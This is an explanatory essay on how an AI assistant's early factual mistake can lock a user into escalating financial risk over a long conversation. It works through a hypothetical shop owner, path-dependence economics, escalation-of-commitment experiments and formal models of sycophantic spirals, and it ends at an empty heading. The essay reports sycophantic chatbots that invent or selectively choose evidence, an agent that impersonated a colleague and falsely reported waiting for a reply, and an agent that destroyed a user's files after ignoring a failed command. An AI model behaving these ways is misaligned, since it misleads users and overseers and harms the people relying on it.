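# How Early AI Advice Can Lock Users Into Growing Risk Over Long Interactions

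## What it means for early advice to lock a user in

An AI assistant's first recommendation may rest on a factual mistake. If its later advice builds on the same mistake, and the user acts on each piece of it, the user can end up risking far more than they would have accepted at the start. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each studied parts of this process, some of them decades before language models existed. No single study follows it from the first mistake to the final loss, so the evidence for it has to come from studies of the separate parts.

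### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small shop asks an assistant how to grow and mentions that each customer brings in $120. That figure is revenue, but the assistant takes it for profit. On that assumption, any campaign that wins customers for less than $120 each would make money, so the assistant recommends paid advertising.

The owner spends $2,000 on a test and pastes the results into the conversation. The results include the two numbers that matter, the $70 it cost to win each new customer and the $45 in profit each one brought in before advertising costs. The assistant compares the $70 with its $120 figure and calls the test a success. The owner spends $6,000 more, then takes out a $15,000 loan for a third campaign, and is now about to borrow $30,000 against a house. If each new customer continues to cost $70, the figures are as follows.

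| Campaign | Customers won | Return the assistant expects | Actual profit before ad costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 29 | $3,400 | $1,300 | $700 |
| $6,000 | 86 | $10,300 | $3,900 | $2,100 |
| $15,000 | 214 | $25,700 | $9,600 | $5,400 |
| $30,000 (planned) | 429 | $51,400 | $19,300 | $10,700 |

Each dollar of advertising brings back about 64 cents, but the assistant calculated $1.71. Each request looks ordinary on its own, because the last campaign seems to have worked and the owner wants to run a bigger one. Meanwhile, the stakes have grown fifteenfold, so it matters whether evaluators score a single reply or the whole interaction.

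Using AI in a small business is also common. More than three-quarters of owners in a survey reported by Fortune (2026) already do so to some degree. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* reports that 1,256 owners responded in January and February 2026, all participants in the bank's own small-business programme, and that 93% described AI's effect on their business as positive.

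Nobody in the example wants to hurt anyone. Detecting intent is a separate problem, which arises when a user knowingly works toward something harmful and spreads the request over many innocent-looking messages. *TRACE* (2026) offers a scale for that problem, and the shop owner's conversation would be rated at the lowest grade, "no harm signal", from the first message to the house loan.

### The terms, applied to the shop

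A *turn* is one message from the owner and the assistant's reply. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns and the state of the world they leave behind. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trajectory" more narrowly, for the record of one attempt at a task, and reserves "outcome" for the final state of the environment. In its example, a program reports that it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation. The shop example needs the wider sense of "trajectory" because the owner's debt is part of the harm and exists outside the conversation.

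An *agent* is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, as well as giving advice. If the owner had connected the assistant to an advertising account and let it buy the campaigns, the assistant would have been an agent, and each purchase together with its result would also have counted as a turn.

*Context* means the text a model reads before it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. When the shop owner asks about the bank loan, the context already contains the assistant's verdict that the advertising pays. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes adapting within the current context from retrieving stored information about the user and from changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The shop example involves only the first, so the earlier verdict can affect the loan advice even if the model has stored nothing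 about the owner and its parameters haven't changed.

A *premise* is a belief about the facts or the goal on which a recommendation depends. In this example, the premise is that a customer is worth $120 in profit. *Contrary evidence* is information that appears during the interaction and counts against the premise, such as the $45 in the test results. *Revision* means withdrawing or changing the premise and the advice that rested on it. Moving the budget from search advertisements to video would not count as revision, because the new plan would still assume $120 per customer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in failed runs of AI agents. The agents typically responded to trouble by changing the next action while keeping the belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in a different form.

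A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. The owner has spent $23,000 on advertising so far. Whether another $30,000 is worth borrowing depends on the $19,300 that the new campaign would bring back, not on the money already spent.

*Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already decided or spent. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, traces it to organisational research of the late 1970s. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) say an escalation situation contains a series of investments tied to an initial choice, negative feedback about that choice, and an opportunity to continue or withdraw. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, restrict the term to cases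 where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise and the person invests further anyway.

So growing stakes alone do not amount to escalation. The first $2,000 was a reasonable price for information, and if a customer did bring $120 in profit, the later campaigns would have been good business. The term can apply from the $6,000 onward, when the test results are in. Even then, the owner may feel bound by the money already spent, or may simply believe an assistant that has called the test a success. The payments look the same from outside, but learning the correct figure would stop a misinformed owner at once and might not stop one who felt a need to justify the earlier spending.

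Advice can also lead a user to quit too early. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* distinguishes abandoning a successful course too early from persisting too long with a futile one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents, which can hand a task back before gathering enough evidence or carry on after the evidence shows that they need outside help. An assistant that told every shop owner to quit after a disappointing week would not be a better adviser. Formal models of continuing and stopping are attempts to define the boundary between quitting too early and persisting too long.

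*Path dependence* is a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely or practical. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses railways as an example. George Stephenson built early lines to the gauge he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured broader gauges since, but his still accounts for more than half of the world's routes because new track has to fit existing trains and neighbouring lines. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) shows a similar process on a small scale, in a game where models try to identify a hidden article by asking yes-or-no questions. One wrong answer can remove the hidden article from the list of candidates, and later questions, however well chosen, then narrow a list that no longer contains it.

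*Lock-in* is a state in which a better course exists but leaving the present one has become difficult or unlikely. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, place it at the end of a process. Options are open at first, then a choice sets off a self-reinforcing pattern that narrows them, and finally the pattern becomes fixed. They warn that "history matters" is too broad a test, since history affects every decision, so an analysis has to identify the mechanism that reinforces the early choice. In the shop, each campaign that the assistant misreads as a success becomes the argument for the next one, and the loan adds repayments that make growth feel more urgent. Sydow and colleagues reserve lock-in for a nearly complete loss of flexibility. By that standard, the owner is still in the narrowing stage on the day before signing for the house loan, because the owner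 can still say no. The looser definition in the first sentence fits advice better, since the harm can be large long before changing course becomes impossible.

### The links of the chain

The shop's story has six steps: the first advice is wrong, the user commits to it, the model keeps relying on its premise, contrary evidence goes unused, the stakes rise, and backing out becomes costly. Preventing any one of these steps would have spared the owner some or all of the loss. Different kinds of research apply to each step.

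A wrong first recommendation can begin with the user, as it did here with a loosely worded figure. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) examined this in an experiment where people ranked items for a survival scenario with an assistant's help (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy). The more of a person's initial errors reappeared in the assistant's advice, the worse the advice and the person's final ranking were. Because the experiment did not randomly assign how many errors carried over, weaker participants may account for part of the pattern. Simulated conversations in which the facts arrive gradually examine the model's role, by testing whether it gives a full answer before it has the information it needs.

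Bad advice does no harm to someone who ignores it, and people can like advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with an adviser and then decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Giving to charity differs from making a business decision, where the user has asked for expertise and expects to profit from it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the owner will commit to what the assistant recommends. Experiments on people advised by AI directly test whether recommendations lead to commitment, and older experiments on people who made the first choice themselves test what happens after someone commits.

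Experiments on models can test whether the model keeps to its premise. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates the effect by comparing two conversations that differ only in the model's own answer to an earlier question, which the experimenter sets to "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Any difference in how the model answers the next question must then come from that earlier answer. Investment tests, in which a model decides whether to keep funding a failing project, are closer to the shop example, but their results have more possible explanations.

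The most direct material on unused contrary evidence comes from records of agents at work. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The owner's $45, which is visible in the context, is evidence of this sort. But the sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

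The rise in stakes has the least evidence behind it. Laboratory studies of escalation usually build it into the design. In the classic experiment that Dhanda and colleagues repeated, participants first place an imaginary $10 million in one of two company divisions, see how it performs, and then divide another $20 million, an amount set by the experimenter. In the shop, the owner and the assistant increase the sums together, turn by turn. Records of real users' long conversations are the natural place to look for this kind of increase.

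Path-dependence theory concerns courses of action that become hard to leave, and records of AI agents' work offer a way to tell when that happens. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs. It came early, at a median of 28% of the way through, and was usually as ordinary as reading a file. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later. The agent therefore had only a short time to change course, and at that stage it had often not yet edited anything.

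### Lock-in of the model, the user and the world

The model is locked in when its context keeps leading it to rely on the same premise. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It could easily have looked up the right person at any point. This kind of lock-in is often the easiest to escape, because a new conversation starts without the old replies, unless the assistant's memory of the user brings the premise back.

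A user can stay locked in after the model has recovered. The shop owner may have told family and staff that the advertising works, and may have stopped considering anything else. Habit can also keep a user locked in. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people and found that the way each person phrased requests settled within a handful of sessions. Wordings that a person used early recurred 5 to 50 times more often later. The data are correlational, date from 2023 and 2024, and concern only how people opened their conversations. They make it plausible that an owner who began by asking "how much more should I spend?" will keep asking that, but they don't measure the beliefs behind the question.

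Lock-in of the world differs from the other kinds because a change of mind does not undo it. Even if the same assistant gave the owner the correct figure tomorrow, the owner would still owe the bank $15,000. An agent can turn a false premise into a real-world change in seconds. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent did not detect the failure and continued as though the folder existed. The moves that followed reportedly overwrote all but one of Gupta's files.

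## Theory: when continuing is sensible and when it is lock-in

Continuing with a plan that began in error can be the best remaining choice if abandoning it would now cause greater losses. Economists have studied how early accidents narrow later options, and decision theory gives a rule for deciding whether to continue from one's current position. More recent formal models describe conversations in which a user and a chatbot reinforce the same false belief.

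### How early accidents persist

A simple model of path dependence is the Pólya urn, which David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, uses to explain how one standard can win. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Before the first draw, the expected long-run share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected long-run share rises to 2/3. It stays there because the expected share after a draw always equals the share before it. From two red balls out of three, the next draw leads to 3/4 red with probability 2/3 and to 2/4 red with probability 1/3:

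(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

Drawing a red ball from an urn that already holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share of red only from 50% to about 50.5%. Early draws matter most, even though every draw follows the same rule.

This urn has path dependence without complete lock-in. The share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and after a red first draw, black still ends up in the majority a quarter of the time. One colour takes over only if the reinforcement is stronger. For instance, if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, a red first draw makes the second draw red with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3, and eventually every draw is the same colour.

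*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist Brian Arthur (1983), shows how a market could produce such a takeover. In its model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer's favourite is initially worth three units more than its rival, and each adoption adds one unit. Once either technology is more than three adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer the other one choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. A chance run of buyers with the same preference is enough to create that lead. If each adoption instead made a technology less valuable, buyers would move toward whichever was behind, and the market would split evenly whatever order they came in. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In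 by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), describes the winning path as "not necessarily efficient".

David's historical example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming, and the Remington company had nearly completed the QWERTY layout by 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, used QWERTY from the beginning. Employers had a reason to buy the keyboard that typists knew, and typists had a reason to learn the keyboard that employers owned. Retraining a typist was also expensive, whereas manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

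A shop owner talking to an assistant has no other adopters to follow, but lock-in still requires something that makes each step increase the likelihood of the next. The misread campaign results do this in the shop.

### The objection that people escape bad paths

In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) doubt that markets often trap people this way. They examine a table of payoffs from Arthur's work, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 and B is worth 34. If each buyer considers only the immediate payoff, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could pay early buyers to adopt it and recover the cost later. Buyers who expected a hundred others to adopt B would also choose it without being paid.

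In support of the keyboard story, David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that story too. They say that the layout's inventor, August Dvorak, supervised the Navy study, and that other studies found the layout had little or no advantage.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that persistence alone is weak evidence of market failure, since an early choice can last because it was good, or turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They count it as a market failure only if people had a feasible way to recognise and reach something better, and they find no empirical support for such cases in private markets. David replies in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that their classification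 of path dependence is of little use for studying history.

The test of avoidable error is useful for judging advice, whatever its value for history. The shop owner's mistake was avoidable from the second campaign onward, because the test results already contained the correct figures. If the profit figure had become available only after the third campaign, the earlier losses would have been bad luck. The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are weaker in a private conversation than in a market. A seller of a better technology can advertise to everyone who uses the worse one, but nobody outside the conversation sees the error or would profit from correcting it, unless the owner shows the figures to an accountant or the bank.

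### What past spending should change

The standard rule for making a decision is to compare only the consequences it can still change. Arkes and Blumer, psychologists who studied how people break this rule, state it as "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". The shop's planned campaign shows why. Let W be the owner's wealth before any advertising, and let S be the net amount lost on advertising so far.

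- Stopping now leaves W − S.
- Spending $30,000 wins about 429 customers, who bring in about $19,300, so continuing leaves W − S − $30,000 + $19,300.

The difference is a loss of about $10,700. S cancels out, so the difference would be the same whether the owner had lost nothing so far or a million dollars. The owner has lost about $8,200 on the first three campaigns, and a fourth meant to win that back would bring the total loss to about $18,900. The existing bank debt also cancels out because the owner owes it either way, although it leaves less room to absorb another loss. Only a fact about the future could justify a fourth campaign, such as repeat purchases worth at least another $25 per customer.

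McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that reacting to past spending is rational in many situations. One reason is that past spending can be informative. Someone who has forgotten why a project began may reasonably infer from a large investment that the reasons were once good. *Mnemonomics* (2011) develops a theory of sunk-cost bias based on such limits of memory. In the shop example, past spending isn't evidence of good reasons, because it was based on the same wrong figure. The campaigns did produce useful information, but it counts against continuing.

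McAfee and colleagues also give reputation and limits on money and time as reasons to continue. A builder known for finishing difficult jobs may get better contracts, which can justify finishing one at a loss. A person who has used up most of a budget may be unable to afford a fresh start that would have been better a year earlier. The cost of leaving can also justify continuing. If the owner had already signed a contract for the $30,000 campaign with a $12,000 cancellation fee, going ahead would lose $10,700, which is less than the fee. The owner would be locked in, but continuing would still be the right decision.

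Waiting can have value too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that customers will return often enough to bring in $120 of profit each, and that the $30,000 campaign would then earn about $21,400. Borrowing the money today has an expected loss of about $7,500. Spending $500 to keep the advertising account open until the owner knows whether customers return that often, and borrowing only if they do, has an expected gain of about $1,600. An assistant could therefore sensibly advise the owner to keep the project alive but strongly advise against borrowing today.

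### A threshold for changing plans

AI agents face the same choice when an action fails partway through a task. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) derives a rule for this choice from three payoffs.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Repair the plan | Value of a fresh plan − lost quality − cost of repair − σ × actions changed |
| Make a new plan | Value of a fresh plan − cost of planning − σ × actions changed |
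| Abandon the goal | Value of the best alternative |

σ stands for the disruption that each changed action causes to people or other agents who have relied on the plan. Tewari measures damage as the share of the remaining plan that depends on whatever broke. As that share grows, repair becomes harder and its result worse. The best policy is then to repair the plan below some level of damage and replace it above that level, or to give up if even a fresh plan is worth less than the alternative.

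Tewari's baseline example is a plan of 30 actions, worth 40 units when complete. If σ is zero, replanning is better than repair once the damage exceeds about 32%. Raising σ to 0.25 moves the threshold to about 65%. When σ is about 0.67 or higher, repair is better at any level of damage, which Tewari calls "stability lock-in". As planning takes less effort, reliance by others becomes the only reason to keep a damaged plan. A language model can draft a new plan in seconds, so in Tewari's model an assistant has little reason to protect its old advice unless the user or someone else has already acted on it.

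The amount of rechecking after a failure also depends on how the plan is laid out. If each of the 30 actions depends on the one before, a failure at a random action means rechecking 15.5 actions on average. If the plan consists of three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. The shop's plan is worse than either, because all of it depends on the $120 figure.

Repeated failures complicate the rule. When every revision takes effort, it is sensible to tolerate small problems, and an agent may be right to continue with a plan it would not choose if it were starting over. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to maintain, so if this "patch debt" grows large enough, rebuilding takes less effort than another repair. Checking the extent of the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision.

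These results come from a model, not from observations of working agents. Tewari tested the propositions on computer-generated cases, including 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it doesn't show that real agents face these costs. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject.

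The model also assumes that the agent knows something has gone wrong with its plan, as when an airline cancels a flight. The shop's assistant mistakes a failed campaign for a success, so it never considers whether to repair or replace the plan.

### How a rational user can still spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show how someone who reasons perfectly from what a chatbot reports can still become confident of something false. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of a statement and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

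1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to current belief.
2. The chatbot samples two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random, and a sycophantic reply gives whatever most strengthens the opinion just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, while assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

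Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5. The user therefore passes 99% confidence once the reports on one side outnumber those on the other by twelve. Simulated users almost never became that sure of the falsehood with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

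Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence point the other way, or 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. Most of what the user hears then favours the false view, even though every report is accurate.

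Warning users also helped only in part. Chandra and colleagues told some simulated users exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often its replies are sycophantic. These users spiralled much less, but with a chatbot that could invent evidence, their rate of spiralling still exceeded the impartial baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate began to fall at about 60%, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. Selected truths were harder to detect than inventions, and a chatbot limited to the truth was more dangerous to warned users than one that could invent evidence.

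Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive a related result algebraically. Their chatbot produces examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user has proposed. Averaged over many users, an example leaves belief in each hypothesis unchanged, like the expected share of red in the urn. But an individual user keeps receiving examples that fit one guess and becomes steadily more certain of it. If the chatbot ignores the guess and draws its examples from the process the user is trying to understand, the user converges on the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses under consideration.

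Outside evidence can also break the spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of such spirals leave out every influence on the user except the chatbot. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) add outside information to their model. The strength of the feedback in this model is how much the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery, so reducing either weakens the loop. For a user with no initial leaning, a false belief can sustain itself once this product exceeds 2r, where r is the rate at which the user would otherwise switch between the two views. Strong and authentic evidence can still reverse the belief, but evidence that the assistant selects to please the user strengthens the loop.

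Users could look for outside evidence, but they may check the wrong answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as promised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers toward what users already believe. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate in the opposite direction. An owner who hopes the advertising works is more likely to check a verdict of failure than a verdict of success.

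### What the models can't count

A model can prove that an outcome is possible and identify the conditions that produce it, but it can't show how many real conversations meet those conditions. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible but otherwise arbitrary settings, and in every version of their model, a user who starts out more confident of the truth spirals less often. The 50% rate therefore doesn't estimate how many people a sycophantic chatbot would mislead. The user in their model also never acts on the belief, whereas the shop owner spends money and gets results that could expose the error.

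Work on larger groups has a similar gap. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that mutual trust between people and an AI system can lock a whole group into a false belief when the feedback amplifies itself, but it leaves open how opposing forces would change the result. David likewise cautioned that his keyboard story "does not establish how much of the world works this way".

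The models also leave out the link in the chain where a user stakes more money as confidence grows. That link matters in the shop's case, because the planned $30,000 campaign alone accounts for more than half of the owner's projected loss.

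## Experiments on people who made the first choice themselves

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people put more money into a failing plan because they chose it themselves. These experiments help explain two steps between bad advice and large losses, the user's commitment to a plan and the user's response to bad results. The best-known finding has held up poorly in recent replications, though other reasons for persisting have better support. Most of the experiments involve no adviser, so they apply only indirectly to someone who followed an assistant's recommendation.

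### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, published the classic experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students at the University of Illinois to play the financial officer of a company with falling profits.

1. The company had $10 million in extra development money for one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves. Others read that a previous financial officer had chosen it.
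2. The students saw five years of results. Some learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, and the rest learned the opposite.
3. Every student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

Staw measured how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first investment. Students whose own choice had failed gave it an average of $13.07 million, while those whose predecessor's choice had failed gave it $9.43 million. Students gave less when the division had done well, averaging $9.18 million if they had chosen it themselves and $8.35 million if they had not.

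Staw explained this as self-justification. A bad result suggests that whoever made the choice judged badly. Withdrawing would mean admitting that, while investing more lets them hope that the division will recover and prove the choice right. Someone who inherited the choice has no past judgment to defend. Responsibility should therefore matter most after a failure, and in Staw's data it did, raising the average allocation by $3.64 million after bad results and by only $0.83 million after good ones.

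The task differs from a decision to stop because students had to spend the whole $20 million and could choose only how to divide it between the two divisions. A student could reasonably think that a struggling division needed funds more than a recovering one. That would explain why failing divisions received more overall, but not why they received so much more from the students who had chosen them. Researchers have since given the same task to language models, as in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

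### Two replications

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment in Polish and analysed responses from 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division had done better. Whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and it mattered no more after failure than after success (p = 0.70). Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of reflective thinking predicted who would escalate.

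Dhanda and colleagues followed Staw's materials more closely in their replication. They recruited 400 Americans online and registered their analysis plan in advance. Their participants' average allocations to the first division, in millions of dollars, appear beside those from Staw's study.

| Who chose first | Results | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Bad | 13.07 | 8.41 |
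| Predecessor | Bad | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Participant | Good | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Predecessor | Good | 8.35 | 9.02 |

As in Staw's study, people gave more to a division they had chosen, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But successful divisions received more than failing ones, the reverse of what Staw found. Participants whose own choice had failed moved most of the new money to the other division, as a sensible investor probably would.

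The replication did not find the extra effect of responsibility after failure either, which self-justification specifically predicts. Responsibility raised allocations by $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Staw's original estimate of the extra effect was imprecise. The effect explained about 2.3% of the variance in allocations once the other effects were removed, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.2% to 6.4%. In the replication, it explained 0.3%, with an interval from zero to 1.9%. The intervals overlap, so a small effect remains possible, but the large one in the textbook version looks unlikely.

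Differences in design might account for some of the disagreement. Staw's participants were students working on paper on a campus, while the Americans in the later study were online workers with an average age of 39. Białek and colleagues translated the materials, recruited partly through social media, and dropped a step in which Staw had asked students to justify their first choice in writing. They argued that this step made it hard to separate escalation from the effects of thinking harder about the information. But if people escalate because they need to defend a choice, writing a defence of it might create that need. This possibility matters for conversations with an assistant because users often explain and defend their plans while asking for help. Neither replication tested the written step separately.

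Earlier attempts also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in a marketing setting, and one in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not.

Dhanda and colleagues tested the effect of responsibility again with a smaller wager. They asked 568 people to imagine waiting for a bus with a $10 bet on whether it would arrive soon. Some participants imagined they had made the bet themselves, while others imagined they had taken it over from a friend. The two groups were about equally willing to continue.

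### Liking the plan instead of defending it

People who choose a plan usually like it more than the alternative, and *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2008) proposes that this preference could produce Staw's responsibility effect without self-justification. In Staw's design, the students who chose a division had picked the one they preferred, while many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other division.

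Suppose that everyone gives $12 million to the division they like better and $8 million to the other, whatever the results. Participants who made the first choice then give $12 million to the division they chose. If half of those who inherited a choice prefer the division chosen for them, that group gives it an average of $10 million. The groups differ by $2 million, although nobody in either group is defending a past decision. This hypothetical gap is close to the average gap of $1.9 million in the 2025 replication.

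Dhanda and colleagues' responsibility effect was no larger after failure, so their data fit a stable preference at least as well as self-justification, though they count the effect as support for self-justification. A stable preference cannot explain Staw's original pattern, in which responsibility mattered far more after bad results, but neither replication found that pattern.

What might help depends on why a person sticks with the plan. Someone defending a past decision may need a way to stop without losing face, while someone who simply likes the plan needs a reason to like it less. The same person could also have both motives.

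### Money already spent

The evidence that past spending encourages further spending is broader than the evidence about personal responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, statistically combined the results of many studies on the causes of escalation. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, it covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time.

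A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers publish positive results more often than negative ones. People may also behave differently in real life than in hypothetical spending scenarios. Białek and colleagues describe work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that tested the same people in imaginary scenarios and in a task with actual investment choices. After earlier spending, participants continued more readily in the imaginary scenarios but less readily in the investment task.

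Losses may encourage people to take risks even when they have no past decision to defend. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* explains this with prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses. People who are already losing become less sensitive to each additional dollar lost, so a gamble that might erase the loss becomes attractive. The shop owner is already down about $8,200. Under the earlier assumption of a 10% chance of frequent repeat custom, the $30,000 campaign has a 10% chance of leaving the owner about $13,200 ahead overall and a 90% chance of leaving them about $18,900 behind. The campaign would lose money on average, but it may look like the only way to get the $8,200 back. Few experiments have directly tested how this framing affects escalation.

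Most of the research also tests only one decision to continue, although managers often face a series of them. The shop owner makes three after the first campaign, each for a larger sum. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier mistake can affect later escalation, and that persisting with a failing project had a different effect from abandoning a promising one. Users with different past experiences may therefore respond differently to the same advice.

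### The reputation of people who persist

Other people may reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) recruited 3,888 people for three experiments and analysed responses from the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others read that the executive abandoned it. Participants rated the executive who persisted as more honest and more caring, by about 0.4 standard deviations each. The difference in ratings of competence was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Participants apparently saw persistence more as a sign of good character than of good judgement.

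The second experiment tested these impressions with money. Participants received a small bonus and could send any part of it to someone who had supposedly faced the executive's choice. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their bonus to a person who had persisted and 47% to a person who had stopped, a difference that Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more money.

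In the third experiment, participants made the executive's choice themselves and then decided how much money to return to a partner. Those who persisted returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who stopped. So the trust was slightly justified, at least in this game. But because participants chose whether to persist, the experiment does not show that persisting makes people more trustworthy. People who care about keeping their word may be more likely both to persist and to return more money.

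Participants were also about equally likely to persist whether or not their partner could see the choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed the expectation that they should see things through. If so, talking privately with an assistant would not remove the pressure to persist. The shop owner might feel it while typing alone, and feel it more strongly after telling family and staff that the advertising works.

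### Continuing as an action

Bad news can make people want to act, and in many escalation experiments the obvious action is to invest more money. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, tested whether describing the options differently changes the decision. Participants imagined running a $10 million project to hide aircraft from radar. They had spent half the money, and a competitor had just launched a better design.

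One group read that the project would close unless they authorised the next budget, and another read that it would continue unless they stopped it. Participants then rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average rating was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. The gap was smaller in three later experiments with other participants, at about 9 to 11 points. Across all four experiments, the average difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53.

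People were less willing to continue when continuing was the default, which is surprising because people often stick with the default. The company had already approved the whole budget only in the version where stopping required action, but this probably does not explain the result, since an approved budget should make continuing easier.

Feldman and Wong suggest that Staw's task may have encouraged escalation in the same way, by presenting further investment as the active response to failure. An assistant could have a similar effect if it answers a disappointing report by offering to build the next campaign, because this presents continuing as the next step and stopping as doing nothing. It could instead offer to close the advertising account, work out the remaining debt and draft a message to the bank. Feldman and Wong's results suggest that this would help some users stop, though the experiments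 measured stated willingness to invest in an imaginary company, not money spent.

### What makes people stop

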